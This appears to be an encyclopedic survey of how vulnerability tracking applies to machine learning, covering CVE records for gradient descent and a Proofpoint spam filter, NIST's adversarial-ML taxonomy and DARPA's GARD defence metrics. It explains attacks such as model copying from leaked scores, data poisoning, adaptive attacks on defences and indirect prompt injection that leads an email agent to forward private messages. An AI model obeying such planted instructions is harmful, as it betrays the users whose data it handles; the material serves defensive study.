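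Analysts also score most flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Four of its eight basic questions concern how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. The other four concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and whether that damage spreads beyond the flawed component. Microsoft's bug bar served a similar purpose within the company.

### CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability

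CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition doesn't mention an attacker, and the causes CERT/CC lists include design decisions and changes in the environment. Allen Householder of CERT/CC illustrated environmental change with buildings, which were not vulnerable to aeroplanes until aeroplanes existed. Similarly, a sticker on a stop sign became a security problem only when people put image classifiers in self-driving cars.

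Spring and colleagues used the definition more narrowly than its literal wording, which covers a system that breaks a security policy without outside interference. Both of their main examples involved an attacker, and they left out fairness, equity and stability because people don't usually consider these security questions.

### Flaws in libraries, models and algorithms

The routine works without changes for a bug in a machine-learning library. TensorFlow, Google's toolkit for building models, had a buffer overflow (CVE-2018-10055) that its developers could fix by correcting the code. The routine is harder to apply to a flaw in one trained model, such as a person detector that overlooks anyone wearing a certain T-shirt. It is harder still to apply to a flaw in a training algorithm, because every model trained with it may inherit the flaw. The closest precedent is a weakness in MD5, a cryptographic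 algorithm.

| Where the flaw is | Example | Who could take responsibility | Remedy | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Buffer overflow in TensorFlow | The library's developers | Correct the code | CVE-2018-10055 |
| Trained model | Detectors fooled by a T-shirt | Whoever released the model | Retraining, with no guarantee | None |
| Training algorithm | Gradient descent | Nobody obvious | None known | None |
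| Cryptographic algorithm | MD5 | A standards body | Switch to another algorithm | CVE-2004-2761 |

### The note on gradient descent

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that this type of algorithm "can always be fooled or manipulated if the adversary can interact with it". In the attacks CERT/CC knew of, finding a misleading input took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. One of its examples was an audio clip that speech software transcribes as whatever the attacker chooses. In another, stickers on the road made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course.

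CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended several layers of protection around the model and adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. It notified no vendors because the warning wasn't about any particular product. The note has blank severity fields and no CVE identifier.

Parts of the note are doubtful. CERT/CC stated formally that an attacker can change an input's label by altering the input by less than some arbitrary limit. If that means any limit at all, the claim is too strong, because a network's output normally changes gradually with its input, so a small enough alteration will leave most labels unchanged. CERT/CC may also be wrong to blame gradient descent, since a linear spam filter has the same weakness however its developers chose the weights. Adversarial training, which CERT/CC recommended, normally uses gradient descent too,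 so a developer who followed that advice would still have a model of the kind CERT/CC warned about.

### Where the routine breaks

In their first thought experiment, Spring and colleagues imagined that this note had a CVE identifier and followed it through the usual process for handling vulnerabilities. Discovery would hardly change, although the people who wrote more than 1,900 papers on adversarial machine learning would now count as vulnerability researchers.

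The first serious problem is assigning a severity score. CVSS scores are based on the worst reasonable outcome, which is hard to determine for an algorithm with so many uses. An attacker could plausibly work over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without a password or any action by the victim. The damage could spread from the model to a car that relies on it, and a crash would mean a severe loss of both integrity and availability. Even with no loss of confidentiality, the score is 10.0, the maximum. "On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems" questions whether this score is reasonable and suggests that CVSS may be at fault, since its scoring of medical devices and robots has also been criticized.

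Analysts would then have to find out which products were affected. Companies rarely disclose their training algorithms, and some might argue that their choice of algorithm is a trade secret. A simple scan probably couldn't detect the flaw, so for some years staff would have to record it by hand in their lists of software.

It is also unclear whom to contact about the flaw, because nobody owns gradient descent. Researchers described the basic version for neural networks in the late 1980s, but they aren't responsible for maintaining it. The two fields' disclosure customs also conflict, because security researchers usually give a software maker time to prepare a patch before they publish, while machine-learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone.

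Administrators have no patch to install for a flaw in a model, and the model may need retraining instead. Some companies retrain their models continuously or adapt a central model separately on many devices. Musser and colleagues point out that an attack or remedy that works on one version may then fail on another.

Owners can restrict access to a vulnerable model or stop using it. For this reason, Spring and colleagues called it "a bit overly dramatic" to suggest that everyone might learn which systems are vulnerable and be able to do nothing about it. They thought owners might discover they had taken on more risk than they realised, and reconsider whether they needed the model.

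### The precedent of MD5

MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software can compare fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a file. This is secure only if nobody can find a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint. Researchers found ways to produce collisions, and by 2008 the attacks were practical. A forger could get approval for a harmless file and then substitute a harmful one with the same fingerprint. Correcting the code would not have helped, because even a program that calculated MD5 perfectly was insecure. The weakness still received a software vulnerability identifier, CVE-2004-2761.

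The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published the specification for MD5 and could act as the vendor for CVE purposes. Developers could also replace MD5 with a stronger hash function. Gradient descent has no such standards body, and nobody knows a secure way to train a model with it.

Under the CVE rules of 2020, a vulnerability could get an identifier even if it had no fix. If developers could use a specification securely, each product that used it insecurely got its own identifier. Floating-point arithmetic, for example, has known errors and known ways to avoid them. If there was no secure way to use a specification, a single identifier covered every product. The paper concluded that gradient descent fell under the second rule and that VU#425163 deserved an identifier.

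Several of them still disagreed with that result, as did some CERT/CC analysts. They thought the note belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of general types of flaw, such as buffer overflows. Many organisations have to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, which they can't do if no one knows how to fix it. Some models also never receive input that an attacker could control. The paper makes no final recommendation.

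### An identifier for one trained model

In the second thought experiment, the identifier goes to a trained model, in an imaginary record called "CVE-tee". It is based on a real study in which a printed T-shirt hid its wearer from two well-known object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. A trained model is more like an ordinary product than an algorithm is, because it has versions and may stay in use for years. Analysts can also give more specific advice about it. For example, a site owner could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, since a misleading heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

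Another problem was that developers had rebuilt both detectors many times, and nobody had a list of the products that used them. In 2020 an attacker could defeat any model whose defenses they knew, so every released model would have an unresolved vulnerability record. The paper estimated that this would add at most several hundred records a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. It gave more weight to the risk that researchers would see a CVE identifier as a black mark and stop sharing their models.

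Apple may already have provided a real example when it fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID login system, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave no details, so the case shows little about how to repair a model.

### The Proofpoint case

A clearer case, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, was published on 30 March 2020, eleven days after CERT/CC's note. It concerns an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its spam scores into message headers. An attacker who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the scoring model, use it to learn what improved a score, and write malicious emails that scored better.

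Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected but disputed how much the attack could achieve. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. The copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam.

Its main advice was to reject messages to nonexistent addresses, because another mail server might otherwise bounce them with the filter's scores still attached. Customers could also stop adding the scores to messages. Neither measure changed the model, and Proofpoint classed the remedy as a temporary fix in its severity rating. The routine worked reasonably well here because one company was responsible for the product and its customers could stop the scores from leaking.

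The severity score is very different from the one in the first thought experiment.

| CVSS question | Gradient descent (hypothetical) | Proofpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | High |
| What access is needed first? | None | None |
| Must a user do something? | No | No |
| Does damage spread to other components? | Yes | No |
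| Loss of confidentiality | None | Low |
| Loss of integrity | High | None |
| Loss of availability | High | None |
| Score | 10.0 | 3.7 |

MITRE recorded no loss of integrity for the Proofpoint flaw, although the attacker's goal was to get malicious email past the filter. Adding a low loss of integrity would have raised the score to 4.8 and the severity from "low" to "medium". NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) assigns the flaw to "Incorrect Comparison", a weakness in which a program compares two things wrongly. That definition doesn't describe a model that attackers can copy from its scores.

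### Identifiers as a trading zone

Spring and colleagues wanted to create a "trading zone" between machine-learning engineers, software architects and security staff. They took the term from Peter Galison, a historian of science, who used it for settings where groups with different beliefs exchange things that each of them values. The groups can agree on how to trade without agreeing on what the objects mean.

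A CVE identifier can serve as a "boundary object", something that different groups recognise and can use for their own purposes. A cryptographer reads CVE-2004-2761 as a mathematical result about collisions, while an administrator reads it as the task of finding systems that use MD5 and replacing it. They need some common language to cooperate, but not a shared theory of hash functions.

Adversarial machine learning had little shared vocabulary, and even "threat model" meant different things to machine-learning researchers and security staff. Researchers usually state a threat model as a mathematical assumption, such as a limit on how much each pixel can change. Security staff base theirs on evidence of what attackers have done or can do. A limit on each pixel looks strange to them because an intruder with permission to alter a file can usually alter all of it.

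Most efforts so far, including Microsoft's catalogue, had tried to teach system owners the vocabulary of machine learning. The authors hoped that identifiers would also introduce machine-learning researchers to the language of security operations. They had told NIST that its draft vocabulary lacked this language. They wrote only that an identifier for gradient descent might start some conversations. Gradient descent never received one, so nobody has tested the idea on the case they chose. The Proofpoint record is a small example of what they wanted, because it links the researchers' slides and code to the company's advice and, since 2024, to the matching case study in ATLAS.

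### The CVE Program in 2025 and 2026

The CVE Program has since opened its rules to AI, at least formally. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) barred organisations from deciding whether to assign an identifier based solely on a product's use of machine learning. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop that October summarise this as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The rules also barred organisations from refusing an identifier because no fix was available.

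Other parts of the 2024 rules were less favorable to treating model flaws as vulnerabilities. Getting past a detector didn't normally count as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claimed to detect the pattern in question, so a new case like Proofpoint's might not have qualified. The CVE Program also combined CERT/CC's definition with a narrower one, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A newer edition, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026.

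General rules didn't settle individual cases. When the program's AI working group asked its members which flaws should get identifiers, the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January. By October the group had drafted a guide for companies that release AI products. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that the guide covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group thought most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

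NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, defends a similar position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It argues that a CVE identifier should help users find and repair a particular flaw, and that a record that a model can be fooled or copied only repeats what is true of every model. If an application lets attackers send unlimited queries, the company would assign the flaw to the application. It makes an exception for deliberately poisoned models, because users can identify the compromised file and remove it.

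This fits the Proofpoint case well, since the leak came from the software around the model. It fits a doctored road sign less well, because a carmaker can't stop strangers from putting things in front of a camera, though it can add other sensors to check the camera's readings.

OpenAI (2025) made a similar distinction that November. It assigns CVE identifiers to important security flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report separately.

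Some CERT/CC analysts had wanted to add gradient descent to the CWE list, which now has a clearer place for flaws common to many models. In April 2026 MITRE added a category called *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, with four entries. One is CWE-1039, on adversarial inputs, which already existed in 2020. The others concern prompts, unchecked outputs and unsafe settings in generative AI. None specifically covers poisoning, model theft or membership inference, and MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them.

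Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that the CVE Program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE identifiers. The pilot covers vulnerabilities their models discover in certain software. According to the CVE Program, if the software's maker can't assign identifiers itself, OpenAI or Anthropic may publish a record after 72 hours, provided nobody else has done so.

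## NIST's vocabulary of attacks and defences

Spring and colleagues hoped that CVE identifiers would help machine-learning researchers and security staff understand each other. NIST had already tried to give the two groups a common vocabulary. On 30 October 2019, nearly five months before CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, it published Draft NISTIR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The draft sorts attacks and defences into a hierarchy and lists 104 terms. It was meant to support future standards for securing machine learning.

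### How the 2019 draft was put together

Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and her four co-authors worked for MITRE at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a NIST centre. Together they searched for surveys of research on adversarial machine learning, reviewed more than a dozen, and kept the terms that seemed most common. When definitions of a term differed between surveys, the team preferred recent, general and widely used ones. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* was one of the five main sources.

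The draft's structure came from NIST's guide to risk assessment, under which an organisation identifies the threats it faces, its vulnerabilities, the harm that could result and how likely that harm is. The draft's three branches match the first three items, with attacks corresponding to threats, defences (or the lack of them) to vulnerabilities, and consequences to harm. It has no branch for likelihood, which Tabassi and colleagues did not try to estimate because they expected risk to depend heavily on where an organisation used a model.

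Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because consequences also depend on the defences and may not be what the attacker wanted. For example, a spammer might poison a filter so that it misclassifies one advertisement, but damage it so badly that its owner switches it off and it no longer classifies any mail.

### One branch of the taxonomy

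If the labellers from the 2022 industry survey who sabotaged training data had marked phishing emails as legitimate, an analyst could classify the sabotage by going down the "attacks" branch one level at a time.

| Choice at each level | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Technique | The attacker's target and knowledge, which have their own branches |
| Training | Attacks on a finished model |
| Poisoning | Copying the training data without changing it |
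| Direct poisoning | Tampering with raw data before the company processes it |
| Data manipulation | Adding new examples, or altering the learning algorithm |
| Label manipulation | Changing the emails themselves |

The analyst would separately record what the labellers knew. They had seen training data but presumably not the model, so the attack would be "gray box", the draft's term for partial knowledge.

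The draft lists three defences against attacks on training: data encryption, data sanitization and robust statistics. Encryption would not help here, since the labellers need to read the emails. Sanitization means testing how each example affects the model's accuracy and removing those that cause many errors. Robust statistics leaves the bad examples in place but limits how far they can distort the model.

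The last step is to choose a consequence. The draft divides integrity violations into four kinds, which its glossary illustrates with road signs. An attacker can make a model less confident that a stop sign is a stop sign, make it give any wrong answer, make it read every sign as a speed limit, or make it read only stop signs as speed limits. The mislabelled emails belong to the fourth kind, because they lead the filter to mistake one class for another. If the filter made too many mistakes to be usable, the analyst would record an availability violation instead.

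NIST's vocabulary is useful for comparing incidents, because two companies that classify their incidents the same way know they have seen the same kind of attack. It offers less guidance on stopping attacks. Tabassi and colleagues warned that many defences reduce a model's accuracy, and that an attacker can get around several of them by developing the attack on a substitute model that lacks the defence.

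The draft also has some plain mistakes. It defines gradient ascent as a way to find the minimum of a function, when ascent finds a maximum. The glossary is supposed to leave out named algorithms but includes at least three. It omits backdoors, although *BadNets* had described them two years earlier. Eight of the 104 entries only refer the reader to another entry. Readers could report such problems to NIST during the public comment period, which ran until 16 December.

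### The winter hat

April Galyardt, Jonathan Spring and Nathan VanHoudnos of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) responded to NIST's draft. Their most basic objection was that it never mentioned a security policy. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* argues that a system can be secure only relative to a particular policy, and illustrates this with one model used in two places.

The model counts the people in a video frame. It can also save a small picture each time it counts someone, and the owner can turn this feature on or off.

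In the first deployment, the camera watches a door that people open with a badge and a PIN. The policy requires everyone who enters to use both. If one person badges in and the camera counts two, someone has followed them through. In the second, a pharmacy chain uses the same model to count customers waiting in line and predict how many staff it needs. Its policy protects the count from unauthorised people and protects customers' identities, so the picture feature has to stay off.

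Now suppose that the model often fails to notice people in winter hats.

| Event | At the door | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary hat hides someone from the model | Security problem: the person may get in without a badge | Inaccurate count, but no security violation |
| A hat designed to fool the model hides someone | The same security problem | The same inaccurate count |
| The model saves pictures | Helps the owner audit the system | Violates the policy |

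Whether someone breaks a security rule doesn't depend on their intentions. An employee who follows a colleague through the door in an ordinary hat, worn only for warmth, has still entered without a badge. Wearing an adversarial hat to the pharmacy defeats the model but breaks no security rule, since anyone may enter a shop. The pharmacy may still care about the error, which could, for instance, make shops in cold regions look less busy than shops in warm ones, but SEI treats that as a problem of robustness or bias.

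The NIST draft counts any misclassification that an attacker causes as an integrity violation, so the designed hat would be a security matter in the pharmacy as well. It also describes attackers as people with "malevolent intentions", so the wearer's intent matters. SEI preferred an existing NIST definition of an adversary as someone who lacks authorisation or works to defeat a system's protections. A defender can check whether a person had authorisation, but usually not what the person intended.

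If the pharmacy's policy had required accurate counts, either hat would have caused a violation under SEI's test. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability depends on the policy in the same way.

### Too much classification, too little deployment

SEI also thought the draft followed the academic literature too closely. Most of that literature is about classifiers, and many of the glossary's definitions made sense only for them. Poisoning, for example, "aims to increase the number of misclassified samples". But an attacker can also poison a system that sorts unlabelled data into groups, where samples have no correct labels. SEI worried that the definitions would lead people who ran such systems to underestimate their risk.

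This criticism is accurate about the definitions but a little harsh on the draft as a whole. Tabassi and colleagues acknowledged that most research concerned supervised learning, where training examples come with correct answers. They also included a few attacks on other systems, such as one that lures a reinforcement-learning agent into a state the attacker chose.

The other gap was in what happens after a model is deployed. The draft divides a model's life into training and testing. SEI described six sets of data in a working system, including benchmark data, which the owner uses to check that the model still performs well. By tampering with the benchmark data, an attacker could mislead the owner without touching the model. A model that works well could appear to be failing, and the owner would waste money on retraining it. The attacker could also hide a real failure, so that users such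 as intelligence analysts keep trusting bad information.

SEI classed the first attack as "confidence reduction" and found no label in the draft for the second. "Confidence reduction" also seems a poor fit, because the draft uses the term for lowering a model's confidence in its own answer, while this attack lowers only the owner's confidence.

### Words that already had a meaning

NIST also sets cybersecurity standards for US civilian agencies, and its publications already defined many of the draft's terms. SEI listed about twenty terms that conflicted with established usage or were missing.

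| Term | Meaning in the 2019 draft | Established meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | An attacker violates it by getting a chosen output from the model | Protection of information against improper change or destruction |
| Availability | Poor accuracy, quality or access can violate it | Timely and reliable access to information |
| Technique | A type of attack, such as evasion | In ATT&CK, a method that serves one of an intruder's tactics |
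| Poisoning | Tampering with training data or the learning algorithm | Can also mean certain network attacks, such as corrupting stored internet addresses |
| Privacy | Its violation is one kind of confidentiality violation | A broader legal concept, and a human right |

The conflict over integrity can affect what gets reported. A sticker on a stop sign changes no stored information, so a security officer using the established definition might not report a misread sign as an integrity failure, while one using the draft's definition would. The conflict over "technique" is more surprising, because four of the draft's five authors worked for MITRE, which publishes ATT&CK.

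SEI asked NIST to explain how the two sets of definitions corresponded. It did not expect NIST to reconcile every glossary in the field, since the internet's standards bodies and the US military have their own.

### From NISTIR 8269 to NIST AI 100-2

NIST never issued a final version of NISTIR 8269, so anyone who cited its vocabulary between late 2019 and the end of 2022 was citing a draft. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, nevertheless calls it "guidance" on its project page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

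On 8 March 2023 NIST withdrew the draft and replaced it with another, NIST AI 100-2. The new draft was the first version of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy and had only two authors, Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Alina Oprea of Northeastern University. They thanked commenters including the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's federal office for information security, Google and SEI. The draft covered evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks and mentioned language models mostly in passing.

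NIST approved the finished edition on 2 January 2024 and a revised one on 20 March 2025.

| | October 2019 draft | January 2024 edition | March 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | One from NIST, four from MITRE | One from NIST, one from Northeastern University, two from the security company Robust Intelligence | The same four people, plus one each from the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute |
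| Main division | Attacks, defences and consequences | Predictive and generative AI | Predictive and generative AI, with an index of attacks |
| Defences | A separate branch | Discussed with each type of attack | Discussed with each type of attack |
| Generative AI | Only as a tool for attack or defence | A separate part | A separate part, updated and reorganised |
| Language-model agents | Absent | One item in a list | A short section of their own |

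Predictive AI here means models that return a label or a number, such as spam filters. By 2025 the two authors from Robust Intelligence worked for Cisco. The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, so Xander Davies of the UK institute was the only author from another government.

Some definitions moved closer to what SEI had wanted. The 2019 draft defined an ensemble method as a kind of classification that improves robustness. SEI called this too narrow and suggested "a technique that combines the predictions from multiple machine learning algorithms", and Vassilev and colleagues now define it in almost those terms. Their definition of data poisoning requires only that an adversary control part of the training data, and they describe an attack on availability as disrupting "timely and reliable access". SEI may have influenced these changes, but others could easily have made the same points.

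### Generative AI and agents

NIST's vocabulary for generative AI adds a fourth aim to the attacker's usual three, which are breaking availability, integrity or privacy. In 2024 Vassilev and colleagues called it "abuse", meaning an attacker repurposes a system for their own ends, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. In 2025 they replaced it with "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's technical restrictions on the system.

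The 2025 term is narrower than the 2024 one. Someone who asks an unrestricted model to write propaganda has abused it in the 2024 sense, but the 2025 term doesn't apply because they haven't circumvented any restrictions. The owner's restrictions now play much the same role as the policy in the winter hat example, since there is no violation without a rule to break.

Both editions also distinguish two kinds of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person using the model. In an indirect injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a phishing email with a hidden paragraph in white text, and the user is often the victim. These attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and can't reliably tell them apart.

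If an injection succeeds against an agent that can send email, the agent could forward private messages to the attacker or send the malicious instructions to everyone in the user's address book. Security research on agents was still at an early stage in 2025, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Because no known defence stops every injection, they suggest that designers assume some will succeed and limit the harm, for example by using several models with different permissions.

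### What "misaligned outputs" means

The 2025 index gives each attack an identifier. Evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022, and "Misaligned Outputs" is NISTAML.027. The latter appears in a section on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker makes a system produce content that "deviates from benign behavior to align with adversarial objectives". It does not cover systems that pursue the wrong aims on their own, as readers who know the word "alignment" from AI safety might expect.

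Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer an invented refund policy without any attacker being involved, so NISTAML.027 would not apply. The identifier would apply if someone had planted the false policy on a web page for the chatbot to read, even though the customer could have received the same wrong answer.

The 2019 draft deliberately left unintentional causes out of scope, and the 2025 edition does the same for design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues write that resisting attacks may contribute to AI safety, but that adversarial machine learning is "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of" safety or the other qualities people want from AI. They leave the exact relationship to future work.

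### The draft of November 2026

The March 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy is still the latest final version, but a successor is out for comment. The draft, SP 2400-102, is dated 9 November 2026. Maia Hamin, who represented the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, is again an author. The abstract is nearly the same, except that it refers to "SI systems" instead of "AI systems".

SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which NIST (2026) does not define in its announcement. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a separate index for them, a large change from the short section in 2025. Comments close on 18 December 2026.

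### What a vocabulary does without legal force

None of these documents is binding. NIST calls the taxonomy "voluntary guidelines" and states in a footnote to the 2024 and 2025 editions that it creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. Readers can easily miss this. National Law Review called the 2025 edition "guidance" in the headline of an article for lawyers, *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, and even Vassilev refers to "adoption of the standard" in slides about that edition.

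A voluntary vocabulary has an effect when people use it in binding documents, such as contracts. A hospital buying a diagnostic model could require the supplier to test it against evasion (NISTAML.022) and membership inference (NISTAML.033), and both sides could then look up what they had agreed to. Without shared definitions, they might agree on "adversarial testing" while the supplier meant testing for altered images and the hospital expected protection for patients' records.

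Vassilev's slides give this kind of precise reference as a reason for the index, and also mention compliance-checking software and university courses. In June 2025, however, Vassilev and colleagues' page on NIST's website listed an error on the page of the report where the index begins.

NIST also borrows from its own documents in this way. The 2019 draft took its three branches from NIST's risk assessment guide. The 2024 and 2025 editions took their concepts of security, resilience and robustness from its AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. The November 2026 draft keeps the 2025 edition's classification of attacks by the stage of a system's life and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each document made the earlier terms harder to avoid, but NIST's reuse of its own vocabulary is weak evidence that anyone else has adopted it.

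## DARPA's GARD programme and the measurement of defences

Attackers can get around several of the defences listed in NIST's 2019 draft. DARPA had started looking for better ones in February of that year, through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. Hava Siegelmann, the programme's first manager, set a very high aim in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), saying that machine learning had to be "safe and incapable of being deceived".

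### The call of February 2019

DARPA's call for research proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race that defenders were losing because whenever someone published a defence, someone else soon broke it. The most promising defence was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but it was slow and protected only against input changes of a type and size chosen in advance.

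DARPA asked for defences against whole classes of attack and excluded research aimed only at stopping particular attacks. Teams could work on evasion, poisoning or both, but data theft and privacy attacks were out of scope. Every team had to defend models that process still images, as well as models that process audio, video or both.

The programme was to last 48 months, in three phases. In the first phase, which would last 12 months, each model would use one sensor, such as a camera. In the second, which would last 18 months, each model would use several sensors of the same kind. The third phase, also 18 months long, would combine different kinds, such as a camera and a microphone. The attackers would get more resources as the programme went on.

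DARPA divided GARD into theory, defences and testing. An organisation that won the testing contract could not also work on theory or defences, so none would evaluate its own work. A separate government evaluator would design the test scenarios, each with its own threat model.

The teams could use only published attacks, including any that appeared while the programme was running, and were not to invent new ones. This kept them working on defence, but real attackers have no such restriction. The testing team could adapt a published attack to a new scenario, which offset this limitation a little.

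### Two measures of a defence

DARPA's two main measures use four accuracies.

| Accuracy | Under attack? | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | No | None |
| $P$ | Yes | None |
| $B$ | Yes | An existing one, called the baseline |
| $M$ | Yes | The new one |

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers:

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}$$

It is 0 if the defence makes no difference and 1 if it undoes all the damage. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the new defence's gain by the baseline's gain:

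$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DARPA suggested adversarial training as a baseline. A DIBD of 2 means the new defence recovers twice as much accuracy as the baseline.

Suppose a model labels 90% of images correctly and an attack cuts this to 10%. The baseline defence raises accuracy to 40%, and a new defence raises it to 58%. The attack lowered accuracy by 80 percentage points and the new defence recovers 48 of them, so its DFOM is 48/80 = 0.60. The baseline recovers 30 points, so the DIBD is 48/30 = 1.6.

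DARPA set goals for both measures, and a defence had to beat both numbers.

| Phase | DFOM goal | DIBD goal for images | DIBD goal for audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The defence in the example passes Phase 1 for images but misses both Phase 2 goals. To pass Phase 2, it would need accuracy above 70%. An accuracy of 66% would meet the DFOM goal but would not double the baseline's 30-point gain.

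Both measures vary with the inputs that the testers pick, so DARPA wanted to see the spread of results as well as the average. It wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of values from random samples. The call doesn't make clear whether nine out of ten samples have to beat the target or only the best one in ten does, though the stricter reading makes more sense for a programme with "guaranteeing" in its name.

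DARPA also planned to consider computing time, energy use and how much the attacker had to know. A defence that beat its goals but needed an impractical amount of computing would not count as a clear success.

### How the goals depended on the baseline

The two measures are closely related. The baseline has a DFOM of its own, $(B-P)/(N-P)$, and dividing the top and bottom of the DIBD formula by $N-P$ gives

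$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{\text{DFOM of the new defence}}{\text{DFOM of the baseline}}$$

In the example, the baseline's DFOM is 30/80 = 0.375, and 0.60/0.375 is again 1.6.

A defence can't normally do better than undo all the damage, so its DFOM is at most 1 and its DIBD is at most 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. In the example that limit is about 2.7, so even a perfect defence would miss the final image goal of 3 because the baseline's DFOM is too high.

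The final goals for audio and video were far more sensitive to this. A DIBD above 100 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. In the example, accuracy with the baseline would have to be below 10.8%, compared with 10% with no defence.

DARPA may have expected baselines that poor. It knew of no physical attacks or defences for audio in 2019, and most work on video treated it as a series of still images. But the results depend heavily on the attack, as *Scenarios*, in the documentation for GARD's testing software Armory, shows. It gives accuracies for several tests in which the baseline compresses the image or video, which can remove small changes. The last column below shows the DIBD of a hypothetical defence that restores all the lost accuracy.

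| Test | $N$ | $P$ | $B$ | DIBD of a perfect defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images, slight change to the whole picture | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| Overhead images, patch | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.21 | Negative |
| Radar and optical images, patch | 0.583 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Video, very slight changes to frames | 0.92 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| Video, border covering 10% of the picture | 0.92 | 0 | 0.03 | 31 |
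| Video, border covering 15% of the picture | 0.92 | 0 | 0.01 | 92 |

The perfect defence misses the final goal in every row. In the second row, compression makes the model slightly worse, so any defence that helps gets a negative score. In the fourth row, compression works so well that no defence could reach even the Phase 1 goal of 1.3.

The last row comes as close to the goal as the test allows. Armory used 100 videos, so the smallest gain a baseline could show was one video, or 0.01. With that baseline gain, even a model that got all 100 right under attack would have a DIBD of exactly 100, and the goal was more than 100. DARPA's evaluator may have used other baselines and larger tests, which would change these numbers. DFOM doesn't depend on a baseline, so it is safer than DIBD for judging a single defence.

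### How a weak attack flatters a defence

The call mentions a simpler figure, $N-M$, the accuracy still missing once the defence is in place. DARPA warned that people could game it with a weak attack and a weak defence. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 85%, and a defence raises it to 86%. Accuracy is then 4 points short, against 32 in the earlier example, so the defence looks much better by this measure. But its DFOM is only 0.2, because it recovered one of the five points lost.

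DFOM can correct for attacks that are weak against every model, but not for attacks that are strong against an undefended model and ignore the defence. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a GARD-funded paper, gives an example. It tested object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, against adversarial patches, and scored them by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well a detector does this. The undefended detector scored 49.0 on ordinary photographs and 14.4 when each contained a patch of 100 by 100 pixels.

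Saving the pictures as compressed JPEG files raised the score under attack to 37.2 when the attackers had designed their patches for the detector alone. When they took the compression into account, the score fell to 18.0. The DFOM of JPEG compression was therefore 0.66 against the first attack and 0.10 against the second.

The second attack had to account for compression, which rounds numbers off and so leaves no useful gradient for the attacker to follow. Liu and colleagues calculated the gradient as if compression left the picture unchanged, which is close enough to the truth. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack, and a defence has barely been tested if it hasn't been tested against one.

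### The public tools

Siegelmann left before the programme got going, and Bruce Draper, a computer-vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over. In December 2021 the programme released its main tools to the public. DARPA (2021) quotes Draper comparing the release to cryptography, where systems have improved because anyone may try to break them.

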